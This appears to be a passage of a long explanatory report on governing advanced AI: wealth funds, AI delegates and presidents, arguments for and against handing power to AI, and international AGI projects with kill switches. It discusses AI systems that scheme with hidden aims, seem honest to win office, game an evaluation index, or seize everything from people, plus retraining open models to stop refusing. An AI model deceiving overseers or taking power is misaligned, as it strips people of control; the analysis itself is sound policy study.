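Misuse is the most obvious problem. If one person in a million wanted to use AI to make a deadly virus, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Defences that stopped 99.9% of them would still let eight succeed. A reader of Naam's essay asked people to imagine a "wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Naam accepts that AI will do harm, as every technology has, but replies that the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism.

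His argument about defence is strongest for software, which a company can often repair within days. Developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes much longer. Developers could release models widely but train them to refuse requests about viruses, but a skilled user can retrain an open model to stop refusing.

Powerful AIs could also fight one another. Dickens worries that agents with different goals might go to war, take revenge, or threaten to torture someone to make another agent give in, and then carry out the threat. An AI that was slightly ahead would have a reason to stop the others from catching up, so a balance among many might not last.

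Even a stable balance of power would protect only those who were part of it. Dickens points out that most sentient beings are animals, and that nobody is going to give factory-farmed chickens their own superintelligent assistants. Future digital minds, if they could suffer, might be equally unprotected.

Giving everyone the same AI would not keep power balanced if some people could run far more copies of it. Suppose anyone can download a model that does a lawyer's job. A tenant can run one copy on her computer, while her landlord's company can run 10,000. The company could search every ruling on evictions and prepare a separate argument for each judge. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares today's AI to the large, expensive IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Computers later became small enough for people to own, but the post observes that AI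 systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres, because more computing power makes them more capable.

People who rely on those data centres can also lose access suddenly. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for national security reasons, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI floats handing US government 5% stake in company*. It had lifted the restrictions by the start of July. A foreign journalist who used Fable 5 to investigate the American government would have had to find another model during the suspension. It supports Naam's view that she could have found one easily, but she could have done so only because other companies were still free to serve her.

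In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander argues that power would not stay balanced even if everybody owned an AI and these AIs shared the economy's work perfectly equally, because the armed forces "have to take orders from someone". If that person were the president, he could stage a coup whenever he liked and then replace everyone's economic AIs with ones loyal to him.

Citizens with their own AI could use it to expose the president's plans early or disrupt the army's computers. But they could match an army only if they also had weapons, which would make misuse far more dangerous. Wide access to AI therefore doesn't remove the need for armed forces that refuse illegal orders.

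### Who would own what AI earns?

If machines do most of the work, most of the income will go to whoever "owns the robots", as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* puts it. One remedy is a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's money for the long term. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people who own no shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as early and exploratory. According to the news site The Decoder, these ideas also include corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners. Tech Policy Press criticizes the fund's mechanisms as vague.

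Altman first suggested donating shares to the Trump administration in private in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. By July 2026 he was proposing that each leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). It wasn't clear that any of the other developers would agree.

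A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, estimates that paying out 5% of the resulting fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. If the companies gave up only 5% of their shares instead of 50%, the payment would be about $100. Schena (2026) cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies hand over half their stock. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. But President Trump also supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Vice President JD Vance. Tom's Hardware reports that Vance prefers "pre-distribution", which means giving people assets before the profits arrive, to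 cash payments.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes government measures that depend on the unemployment rate. At around 5%, the government would let more people open publicly supported investment accounts and allow the accounts to hold more than index funds, which are currently the only option. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. At unprecedented levels, Anthropic suggests a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or other ways of sharing equity, though it is less certain about these proposals. Anthropic has also published a separate list of ideas it doesn't necessarily endorse, including taxes on automation. Amodei has called for governments to fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law.

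In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman also wondered whether everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to cancer research. This would combine access with ownership. But people who needed money for rent would probably sell their shares, perhaps to the companies that already had the most computers. The law could forbid such sales, as it forbids people to sell their votes, but then a share would be worth little to anyone who didn't need much computing.

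Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that he agreed in principle with creating an AI wealth fund, and asked two ministries to study Sanders's plan and other options. *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (News, 2026) reports that Malaysia already sets conditions for foreign investors. Anwar said that Google was investing $15 billion and would put $146 million, about 1% of that amount, into water infrastructure and train 1,000 young people in AI. A country that can't tax AI companies' shares may have to settle for deals like this one, and Google could build its data centres elsewhere if Malaysia asked for too much.

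### How a public stake would grow

Most taxes are paid in cash, but a company could pay a tax in new shares. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed the kind of tax that Sanders put in his bill. They note that in 1929 the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. A company with 100 million shares could issue 100 million more to a public fund, which would then own half the company. The company would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders would own only half of it.

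A government could also build up a stake slowly. Suppose a company issues new shares to a public fund every year, equal to 1% of all its shares after the issue. The other shareholders' combined stake then shrinks each year to 99% of what it was the year before. If nobody else receives new shares and the fund sells none, the fund holds 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the company after *n* years.

| Years | Fund's share of the company |
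|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 69 | 50% |

The fund holds about 18% after 20 years, not 20%, because each new issue also dilutes its existing shares. AI companies also issue many shares to employees and investors. If these shares equaled another 3% of the total each year, the fund would hold only about 14% after 20 years.

A gradual tax would be easier for shareholders to accept than losing half the company at once, but it might be too slow. If AI replaced most workers within five years, the fund would own less than 5% of the company when those workers needed the money. A legislature would also have 20 chances to repeal the tax before the fund reached 18%.

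### What happened to the funds in Alaska and Norway

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal. Since 1982 the state has also paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, but the formula for the dividend is in an ordinary law, not the constitution.

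That difference mattered when oil prices fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature had to approve the dividend annually, like any other spending. In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full amount of around $3,000, but the legislature paid $1,606 in 2019. Voters had kept their savings, but they couldn't make the state pay the full dividend, even by electing a governor who promised it.

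Norway's oil fund supports the national budget rather than paying citizens directly. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline of spending only the fund's expected long-run return, which they now put at 3% a year. No constitutional clause enforces the guideline. It has lasted because the main parties support it and Norway was already well governed when it found oil. According to the Hoover Institution, the fund is widely regarded as the best governed in the world, yet Norwegian politicians still argue about which companies it should exclude and how it should use its shareholder rights.

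An American AI fund would probably cause bigger arguments than Norway's. Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so neither its income nor Norway's economy depends much on how it votes in any one of them. Sanders's fund would hold a 50% stake in a few of the most powerful American companies. His office says those companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but the public would lose too, because a 5% payout would halve if the shares halved in value.

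### Does a dividend give people power?

Workers can strike and taxpayers can hide income, but someone who lives on a dividend has nothing comparable to withhold. Dean Ball fears that ordinary people will have little or no place in political bargaining if the state can collect its revenue from data centres. A dividend would compensate them for losing that place but would not restore it.

Some forms of sharing would be harder to take away than others.

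| What a person receives | Who could take it away | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly cash dividend | A legislature, in its next budget | Spend or save it |
| Non-voting shares in her own name | A government willing to seize property | Collect the profits or sell the shares |
| A stake in a public fund with votes | Whoever appoints the fund's managers | Influence AI companies, if the managers listen to her |
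| Time on a company's computers | The company, or a government that gives it orders | Use strong AI for her own purposes |
| An open model on her own computer | Only someone who takes the computer | Use weaker AI for her own purposes |

Cutting everyone's dividend would anger voters, but a government could instead stop paying only a few people. If it cut off 500 journalists and protest organisers, hardly anyone else would lose money. People with no other income might then avoid criticising the government. The law could reduce this danger by making payments automatic and giving officials no power to decide who gets them, though someone would still have to enforce that law.

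Sanders tries to give the public power as well as income. His fund would use its votes to block company decisions that would harm Americans. A seven-member commission would manage it. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think these votes matter as much as the money. They warn that a voluntary deal between the companies and Trump would probably give the public non-voting shares or a claim on revenue, which this administration or the next could cancel. They also suspect the companies would get lighter regulation in return.

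The influence a stake brings depends on its voting rights as well as its size. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. A fund with 18% of such a company might collect billions of dollars without ever winning a shareholder vote.

If a fund did control half the votes, a president who filled the commission with allies could influence every leading AI company at once. The companies might also compete less if the same fund owned half of each, and Naam's plural AI depends on their rivalry. Dividing the shares among several funds, with different bodies choosing the managers of each, would reduce both problems, but no single fund could then block a decision on its own.

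Ownership could also make citizens less willing to restrain AI companies. Monitor.hr's *Filantropi s agendom*, a short Croatian news digest, reports that experts warn that owning a small stake sets people's interest in keeping their jobs against their interest in a rising share price. A pensioner who owned AI shares might oppose a safety rule that would lower their value, even if she feared the technology.

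Money can still buy some independence if people get enough of it and can save it. A family with two years' expenses in the bank can pay a lawyer, support an opposition newspaper or go without the next dividend. At $1,000 a year, few families could save that much. A larger payment that started while workers still had their wages would let them build up savings before they depended on the government for everything.

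## Should AI systems represent people or govern them?

AI could advise voters, vote on their behalf, hold elected office or rule outright. AI advisers and delegates could make governments more responsive if they worked for the voter rather than the company that made them. Supporters of AI rule argue that an honest and very capable AI would govern better than politicians do. Critics answer that people couldn't tell whether it was governing well and might be unable to remove it, and that even if it governed well, people would no longer govern themselves.

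| Role | What the AI would decide | How people could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nothing | Ignore its advice |
| Personal delegate | How to negotiate and vote for one person | Change its instructions or vote in person |
| Elected head of government | What a president or prime minister decides now | Remove it by election or impeachment |
| Ruler | Laws, policies and possibly its own replacement | Only through a procedure it still obeyed |

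### Advice for voters

The political economist Andrew Hall uses the term "political superintelligence" for tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand politics and act more effectively, not for a machine that settles political disputes for them. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he divides the work into three layers: AI that informs people, AI that represents them, and rules about who controls the AI.

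Better-informed voters seem to get better government. Hall cites a study of American newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that more intensive coverage left voters better informed about their candidates and less partisan in their voting, and that their legislators worked harder. An AI adviser could do some of what a local paper does, such as telling a bus passenger how her representative voted on fares.

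Today's AI advisers can rely uncritically on the sources available to them. When Hall and his colleagues studied voting advice in Japan, AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, probably because the models could read plenty of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. A party could exploit this weakness by publishing more web pages. Hall wants deals that pay news organisations for access to their work, and better tests of how AI handles political questions.

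### Delegates that negotiate and vote

A delegate would act for someone without asking her each time. Many of Hall's examples are modest, such as following school board meetings, claiming a benefit she had never applied for, or commenting on a planned regulation. Hall reports that JPMorgan is already building an AI system to vote on behalf of $7 trillion in client assets, presumably under human supervision.

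Scott Alexander describes a more ambitious version in the Astral Codex Ten essay that also proposed AI soldiers loyal to democracy. Everyone would train an AI on their political views, perhaps by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite commentator and listing a few disagreements. These AIs would make the laws together, each voting as its owner would if they were better informed and could spend thousands of hours negotiating. Owners could still vote directly on any question they cared about.

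Alexander hopes this would avoid the faults of both elected representatives, who may be corrupt or out of touch, and direct votes, which are too much work for busy people. Californians vote directly on many laws, and interest groups try to take advantage. His made-up example is an End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to ending homelessness and, far down the text, $10 billion to the group that wrote it, which a delegate would notice because it would read the whole act.

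Interest groups would then start wording proposals to sway the AI delegates. In one of Hall's experiments, an AI system matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its advice. A trick that worked on one delegate might work on millions of others the same day.

Delegates' views might also change as they work. Hall and his colleagues found that agents more often adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists after repetitive, grinding tasks. Hall doesn't think the agents were conscious or rebelling. But if a conservative's delegate changed in this way after a year of reading planning applications, it might represent him poorly.

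Even a stable delegate might not be under the voter's control, because the company that runs it can change its behaviour at any time. Hall asks what an agent would do if its user told it to file a complaint against that company. He wants agents to have something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would expose a breach. The "constitutions" that AI companies publish for their models don't provide this, since each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can rewrite it whenever it likes. He suggests a company could promise to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, provided its competitors do the same.

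Delegates could also weaken the secret ballot. Today, someone who sells her vote usually can't prove how she voted, so buying votes is a poor investment. A delegate would need instructions, and a buyer, an employer or a violent husband could demand to see them.

It is also unclear what representing someone would mean. Suppose a woman opposes new flats on her street because she thinks they will raise her rent. Her AI delegate concludes that they would lower it, and votes for them. It has served her aim of keeping her rent down, but overruled the only opinion she gave it. Overruling her can keep the delegate from repeating her mistakes, but if it did so often, it would be governing her.

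### Experiments with AI legislatures

Hall gave a group of AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, but they got almost nothing of substance done. He thinks better design could solve this.

In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) tested whether different institutions would change how AI agents governed. Their simulated society had ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The researchers gave the agents traumatic memories, fears and hidden agendas. Each simulation ran for ten rounds. The agents faced a 40% budget shortfall in round four, then a water shortage in round nine, along with rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to political allies.

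Some societies had a minimal charter with weak enforcement. Others had a charter of principles, such as putting public welfare first and ensuring that minorities could take part. The researchers added these principles to the instructions for the legislators and the executive. The agents either debated freely or had an AI mediator that looked for compromises. To measure abuse of power, the researchers used software to search speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving or anti-democratic language, such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate. The software combined the results into a "power-preservation index", on which a higher score is worse.

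| Set-up | Power-preservation index | Change in citizens' welfare | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | −0.21 | 2 |
| Charter of principles, free debate | 0.92 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Charter of principles, AI mediator | 0.45 | 0.18 | 9 |

The charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again. All three set-ups used first-past-the-post elections, so these results can't show whether proportional representation would have helped. They also can't show whether the mediator would have worked without the charter. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran each set-up only a few times and that their index could miss subtle manipulation. A simpler reason to doubt the results is that the index measured talk, and a language model told to put public welfare first will probably talk about it more.

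AI mediation has also done fairly well with human participants. Srinivasan and Patapati cite a trial that Michael Tessler and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. The AI system read people's opinions on political questions and drafted statements that a whole group might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the discussions left groups less divided.

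We can learn only a little about superintelligence from either experiment. The simulated politicians ran on DeepSeek-R1 and the mediator on GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The politicians had no army to command, and their simulation ended after round ten, so they had no later rounds to plan for. A far more capable agent might work out which phrases raised its score and avoid them. In the trial with people, participants understood the questions and could reject a statement they disliked, so they never had to trust the AI on a matter they couldn't judge.

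### An AI president

Alexander's AI soldiers would stop a coup, but they wouldn't stop voters from electing corrupt politicians. He imagines candidates who use AI-made propaganda to frighten the country into voting for them and then hand its wealth to their friends. He asks why honest AI shouldn't also govern if the army already relies on it. The smallest change that would allow this is a constitutional amendment letting an AI run for president.

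Alexander pictures a 2028 ballot with four well-known politicians and an imaginary future AI model, Claude 10. The model is smarter than the politicians, can't lie, wants only to serve, and is humble enough to consult wiser people where it falls short. Its policies are also the closest to the reader's own. Alexander thinks that bad politicians already cause deaths, and that it would be hard to justify choosing one over a better candidate merely because the better candidate is an AI. He expects many readers to insist that the story must end badly.

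Real voters would face a harder choice, because nobody could guarantee that the candidate was as described. Parties and companies would enter their own AI candidates, and the easiest way to win would be to train one to seem honest and humble. Voters couldn't tell from talking to the candidates which ones really were honest and humble.

The company that built the winning model could also retrain it halfway through the term, which would give the country a new president without an election. A law could forbid any changes, but the president would then keep its faults for four years unless Congress removed it.

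An AI president could also do much more than a human one. A person can read only a few hundred pages a day, so ministers and officials make most decisions. An AI could make them all itself, and the people who now slow a president down would have little left to do.

### The case for AI rule

Alexander uses "handover" to mean putting aligned AI in control because that might serve people best. He distinguishes this from "successionism", the belief that AI should succeed humans as rulers of Earth even if it kills them or tramples on their interests. He considers successionism very bad. He sees the liberal state as a service provider that helps people pursue their own goals by supplying public order, redistribution and coordination. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, a city would use them, and he would treat lawmaking the same way.

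The comparison leaves out the government's power over its customers. A city can dismiss a rubbish company because the company doesn't run the courts or the police. A government decides who pays, who benefits and what happens to anyone who refuses. An AI that supplied all government services would run the courts and the police too, so it would control the means of dismissing it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more detailed case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He thinks AI could be more virtuous than people because developers, unlike evolution, can aim for virtue. He also thinks it could be much more intelligent, and quick enough to respond when technology changes faster than people can make decisions.

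He wouldn't hand power to an AI yet. Developers would first need strong evidence that the AI wasn't secretly scheming and that its preferences were stable. It would also have to be good at moral philosophy, willing to change its mind, and far more intelligent than people before it took over most decisions. He would start it on less important work, such as running a company, and then let it advise on major decisions before it made them alone.

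Alexander argues that an AI government would serve people's own goals, while Bentham's Bulldog wants it to do what is right even when people object. He thinks, for example, that people would keep ignoring the suffering of wild animals whatever an AI adviser told them. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and he doubts that ours is the first to avoid them.

He also guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without such guidance would have less than 10% of that. He expects the unguided future if people keep control, so his guesses imply that they would lose over 99% of the value they could have achieved. These guesses rely on AI answering moral questions that philosophers have failed to settle. Most of the value would also belong to digital minds, which may never be able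 to feel anything.

One of his routes to handover is to give such minds political rights. They could eventually outnumber and outvote people without anyone abolishing elections. A cap on AI votes, one of the remedies Goldstein and Salib list, would block this route.

### Could people tell whether it was governing well?

If an AI made 1,000 important decisions on trial without a disaster, we could be about 95% confident that it causes disasters in less than 0.3% of such decisions. That could still mean 30 disasters in the next 10,000. The estimate also holds only if the AI behaves the same way in power as on trial, and an AI with hidden aims might not. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that researchers could detect such aims by studying the AI's internal workings, and expects this to become possible fairly soon after advanced AI arrives.

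The AI's moral judgment would be harder to check. If it recommended something that seemed monstrous, either the AI or the public could be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog would trust it to say whether objective moral truths exist if professional philosophers judged it better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers often admire an argument and reject its conclusion, so they could agree that the AI was brilliant without agreeing that it was right.

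Bentham's Bulldog thinks that letting people keep even a veto over AI would make decisions worse, just as chess champion Magnus Carlsen would play worse if a beginner could veto his moves. But this analogy assumes that the AI shares people's goals, and people would want a veto mainly in case it doesn't.

Even an error-prone human veto could be worth having. Suppose one AI decision in 1,000 would cause a disaster that did 10,000 units of harm, and a human panel wrongly blocked 5% of good decisions, doing one unit of harm each time. The wrong vetoes would do about 0.05 units of harm per decision. If the panel caught just 1% of the disasters, it would prevent 0.1 units per decision, twice as much. But the veto wouldn't stop disasters that no human could recognise, and a slow panel could cause a disaster in an emergency.

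### Would people still govern themselves?

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal object to AI rule even if the AI does everything well. In a democracy, people are supposed to govern together as equals, which includes deciding what matters to them. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a library. An AI that knew every resident might pick the one that would make them happier more often than a vote would. But the residents wouldn't have argued about the choice, persuaded one another or taken responsibility for the result.

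Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. Whoever asks for people's opinions still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. An AI ruler could consult every citizen every day and understand public opinion better than any parliament, but the AI would still make the decisions. Lazar and Pascal don't think it would be enough to have some AI systems control others either. They want institutions run by people to have meaningful control and to use it.

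Bentham's Bulldog replies that voting may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. People already let representatives make most decisions, children can't vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should choose which treatments to develop. The medical example also supports the opposing view, because a surgeon can tell a patient what an operation is likely to do, but the patient decides whether another year of life is worth the pain. Voters similarly decide how much to spend on cancer and how much on schools.

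Still, self-government can't outweigh everything else. If AI rule would reliably save millions of children, a country that refused it would need a very good reason. AI rule would be easier to accept if people could change their minds, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal procedure for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention. This would partly answer the republican objection to living under a power that nobody can remove. But the AI would have to obey the decision, and after 50 years few people would know how to run a ministry. A country that wanted to be able to return to human rule might have to keep some cities or departments under human management for practice.

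Bentham's Bulldog also proposes dividing the universe so that people would control the solar system and AI would decide what to do with everything else. Most people would keep everything they now care about. But the AI would have nearly all the universe's resources, so people would depend on its willingness to keep the agreement.

### The dispute inside the AI industry

Few AI executives defend handover in public. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected it in a post on 22 November, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026). He wants AI to give everyone more agency and believes it can if the whole industry changes course. But in the same post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are. Both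 views can hold only if the industry stops before building such a system or finds a way to control it. In a separate post, Wang noted that Mark Zuckerberg had called on AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI that improves itself.

Most of the suspicion fell on Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some employees there think people will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Dario Amodei called the suggestion that he agreed absurd. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions since ancient times, and that people should refuse to give up self-determination even if the promise is true. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that this argument applies "word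 for word against governance by AI". He would let AI help citizens find common ground, and he distinguishes governing from specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator thezvi finds that this matches Amodei's earlier public statements. But he thinks most leaders of AI companies know that people don't want a handover, and that these leaders have no better plan, so they talk about democracy and hope somebody will work out the details.

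A handover to AI could also happen without anyone choosing it. thezvi quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, as saying that the organisations that embraced AI have been the most successful, and that they give more of themselves to it whatever their original goal was. A law against AI ministers would not apply to a human minister who signs everything her AI adviser drafts, because she still holds the office.

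### What would restrain a self-interested AI ruler?

A handover would be most dangerous if the AI turned out to care only about its own goals. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even such an AI might have reasons to leave people with something. He imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. It can either buy the zinc or steal it. He considers four situations.

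| Situation | Why the AI might hold back | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish it | Punishment would leave it worse off than trading | Punishing it costs people more than the theft |
| People can move to a rival AI's territory | It would lose the people who produce zinc for it | It cares too little about the future |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | People produce more if they keep some of it | It cares too little about the future |
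| It has only one chance to take anything | People produce little to steal unless it pays first | It won't wait for goods it has paid for |

The third situation is the closest to a handover that went wrong. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, and s what it gets each year after that, when people have little reason to work. Let T be what it gets every year from a tax that leaves people enough to keep producing. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. Finally, let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the AI places on getting something next year instead of now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers to tax if

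δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. If the AI takes everything, it gains 60 this year but loses 30 in every later year. It will tax instead if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI that never ages to be patient enough to tax, and so to act like a rational autocrat. It might even limit its own powers, for example by fixing the tax rate, so that people would feel safe producing more.

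This gives Thompson a reason to worry about a safety proposal from some researchers, who want to build AI with only short-term goals because it would have less reason to seek power. He warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have little reason to leave people anything for next year.

The fourth situation comes from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. An AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so if people make only what they need to survive, it has to pay in advance to get more. This works only if the AI can't force people to produce. Thompson calls this the bleakest case, although in his model people do better here than under the AI that taxes them.

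Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But his conclusion also depends on the AI continuing to want what people make. If, after taking everything, it could put machines in the mines and get 50 a year instead of 10, it would never choose to tax, however patient it was, because the tax brings in only 40. A patient AI might even be more dangerous, because it would be more willing to spend ten years building the machines.

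Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, its computing power might be more valuable for designing spacecraft, so it would leave the mining to people. This explains why an AI might trade with people if keeping them used up nothing it needed, but people need land, food and energy that it could use for something else. Horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but most farmers stopped keeping them because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

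## Should one body control superintelligence, or should it be delayed?

Some writers would put superintelligence under a single authority, which could be one government, a group of allies, a world organisation or a company with shareholders around the world. A project without rivals could go slowly without being overtaken, but perhaps nobody outside it would be strong enough to stop it. Others would delay superintelligence until there are better ways to restrain whoever controls it. The two ideas overlap, because a delay would need an authority strong enough to enforce it.

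### Four possible owners

A national project would resemble the Manhattan Project, in which the US government built the atomic bomb. One government would own the AI, and other countries would have no vote. Only that country's voters, legislature and courts could restrain the project's managers, and advanced AI might weaken all three.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that such a project would also be very unequal. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If each of them had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, on a scale from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to 1 when one person owns everything. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for the world's company shares is 0.90 to 0.92, so a government project could spread ownership less widely than the stock market does. But the Gini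 coefficient measures inequality of money better than inequality of power here, because a poor American would have a vote in how the government ran its project but probably no shares in a company.

A project run by the United Nations would include the most people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) accepts that it would be more legitimate than one run by a few allies. But it would be harder to set up, would concede more to authoritarian countries, and could be blocked in the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Bostrom adds that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets, so a spy might steal a dangerous model before anyone had made it safe.

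Forethought prefers a joint project led by the United States and its allies. Bostrom suggests leaving AGI to one or more companies in which people and governments around the world could buy shares.

| Proposal | Who would own it | Who would vote | How a member could leave | What would restrain the managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | That country's voters, indirectly | Other countries would never have joined | Domestic courts and legislature |
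| Joint project of allies | Member states and private investors | States, according to their stakes | The draft treaty has no procedure | Two-thirds votes, kill switches and divided access to the AI |
| World body | Member states | States, perhaps with vetoes for a few | By withdrawing from the treaty, if it allowed this | Other members, if they could agree |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | Shareholders, some with far more votes than others | By selling their shares | The board, the host government and foreign-held kill switches |

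### How Intelsat shared out its votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases the case for a joint project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone but invited partners to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Members paid for the satellites, earned a return, and voted in proportion to their use of the network. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network.

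In 1964 the United States had 60.1% of the votes. The rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, which left about 31% for the Europeans.

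| Who voted in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Important decision | Budget after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 60.1% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| US, Canada, Australia and Japan | 68.6% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| US and all the Europeans | 91.5% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 39.9% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The Europeans could hold up a budget for 60 days, but they couldn't block it forever if the United States won over its other three allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

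In 1973, a permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), replaced these rules. It stopped any member of the board from casting more than 40% of the votes. A major decision needed either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share. On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore outvote the United States, which had been impossible under the earlier rules. The board could also dismiss the organisation's director general for cause.

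Members could also leave Intelsat. The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice in September 1976 and left three months later, according to the United Nations' text. A country that wanted its own satellites had to consult Intelsat first, but Intelsat could only make recommendations.

In 1964, the United States accepted less power over Intelsat after 1973 to get a quick deal. Forethought explains that everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the United States wanted to make the early decisions while it was still ahead. It also risked little by losing a vote later, because nobody could use Intelsat's satellites to conquer another member.

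### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan would apply similar rules to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies wouldn't get votes.

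The United States could settle most questions alone. Major ones, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It could then win a two-thirds vote alone, and the only real limit would be that five other founders had to agree. However, the draft treaty attached to the plan requires only the two-thirds vote.

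The plan also has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. But once the model was running in an American data centre, its operators might be able to copy it. A government with its own copy and enough spare computers could ignore the kill switches.

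A country that left and trained its own advanced models would lose all AI-related trade with the members, so leaving would be much harder than it was for Taiwan to leave Intelsat.

Like Intelsat, the project would begin with temporary rules. Members would agree on permanent ones within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This timing could be a serious weakness. Today the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get advanced chips, which gives its partners some leverage. Five years after AGI, it might have all the chips it needed. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead is growing.

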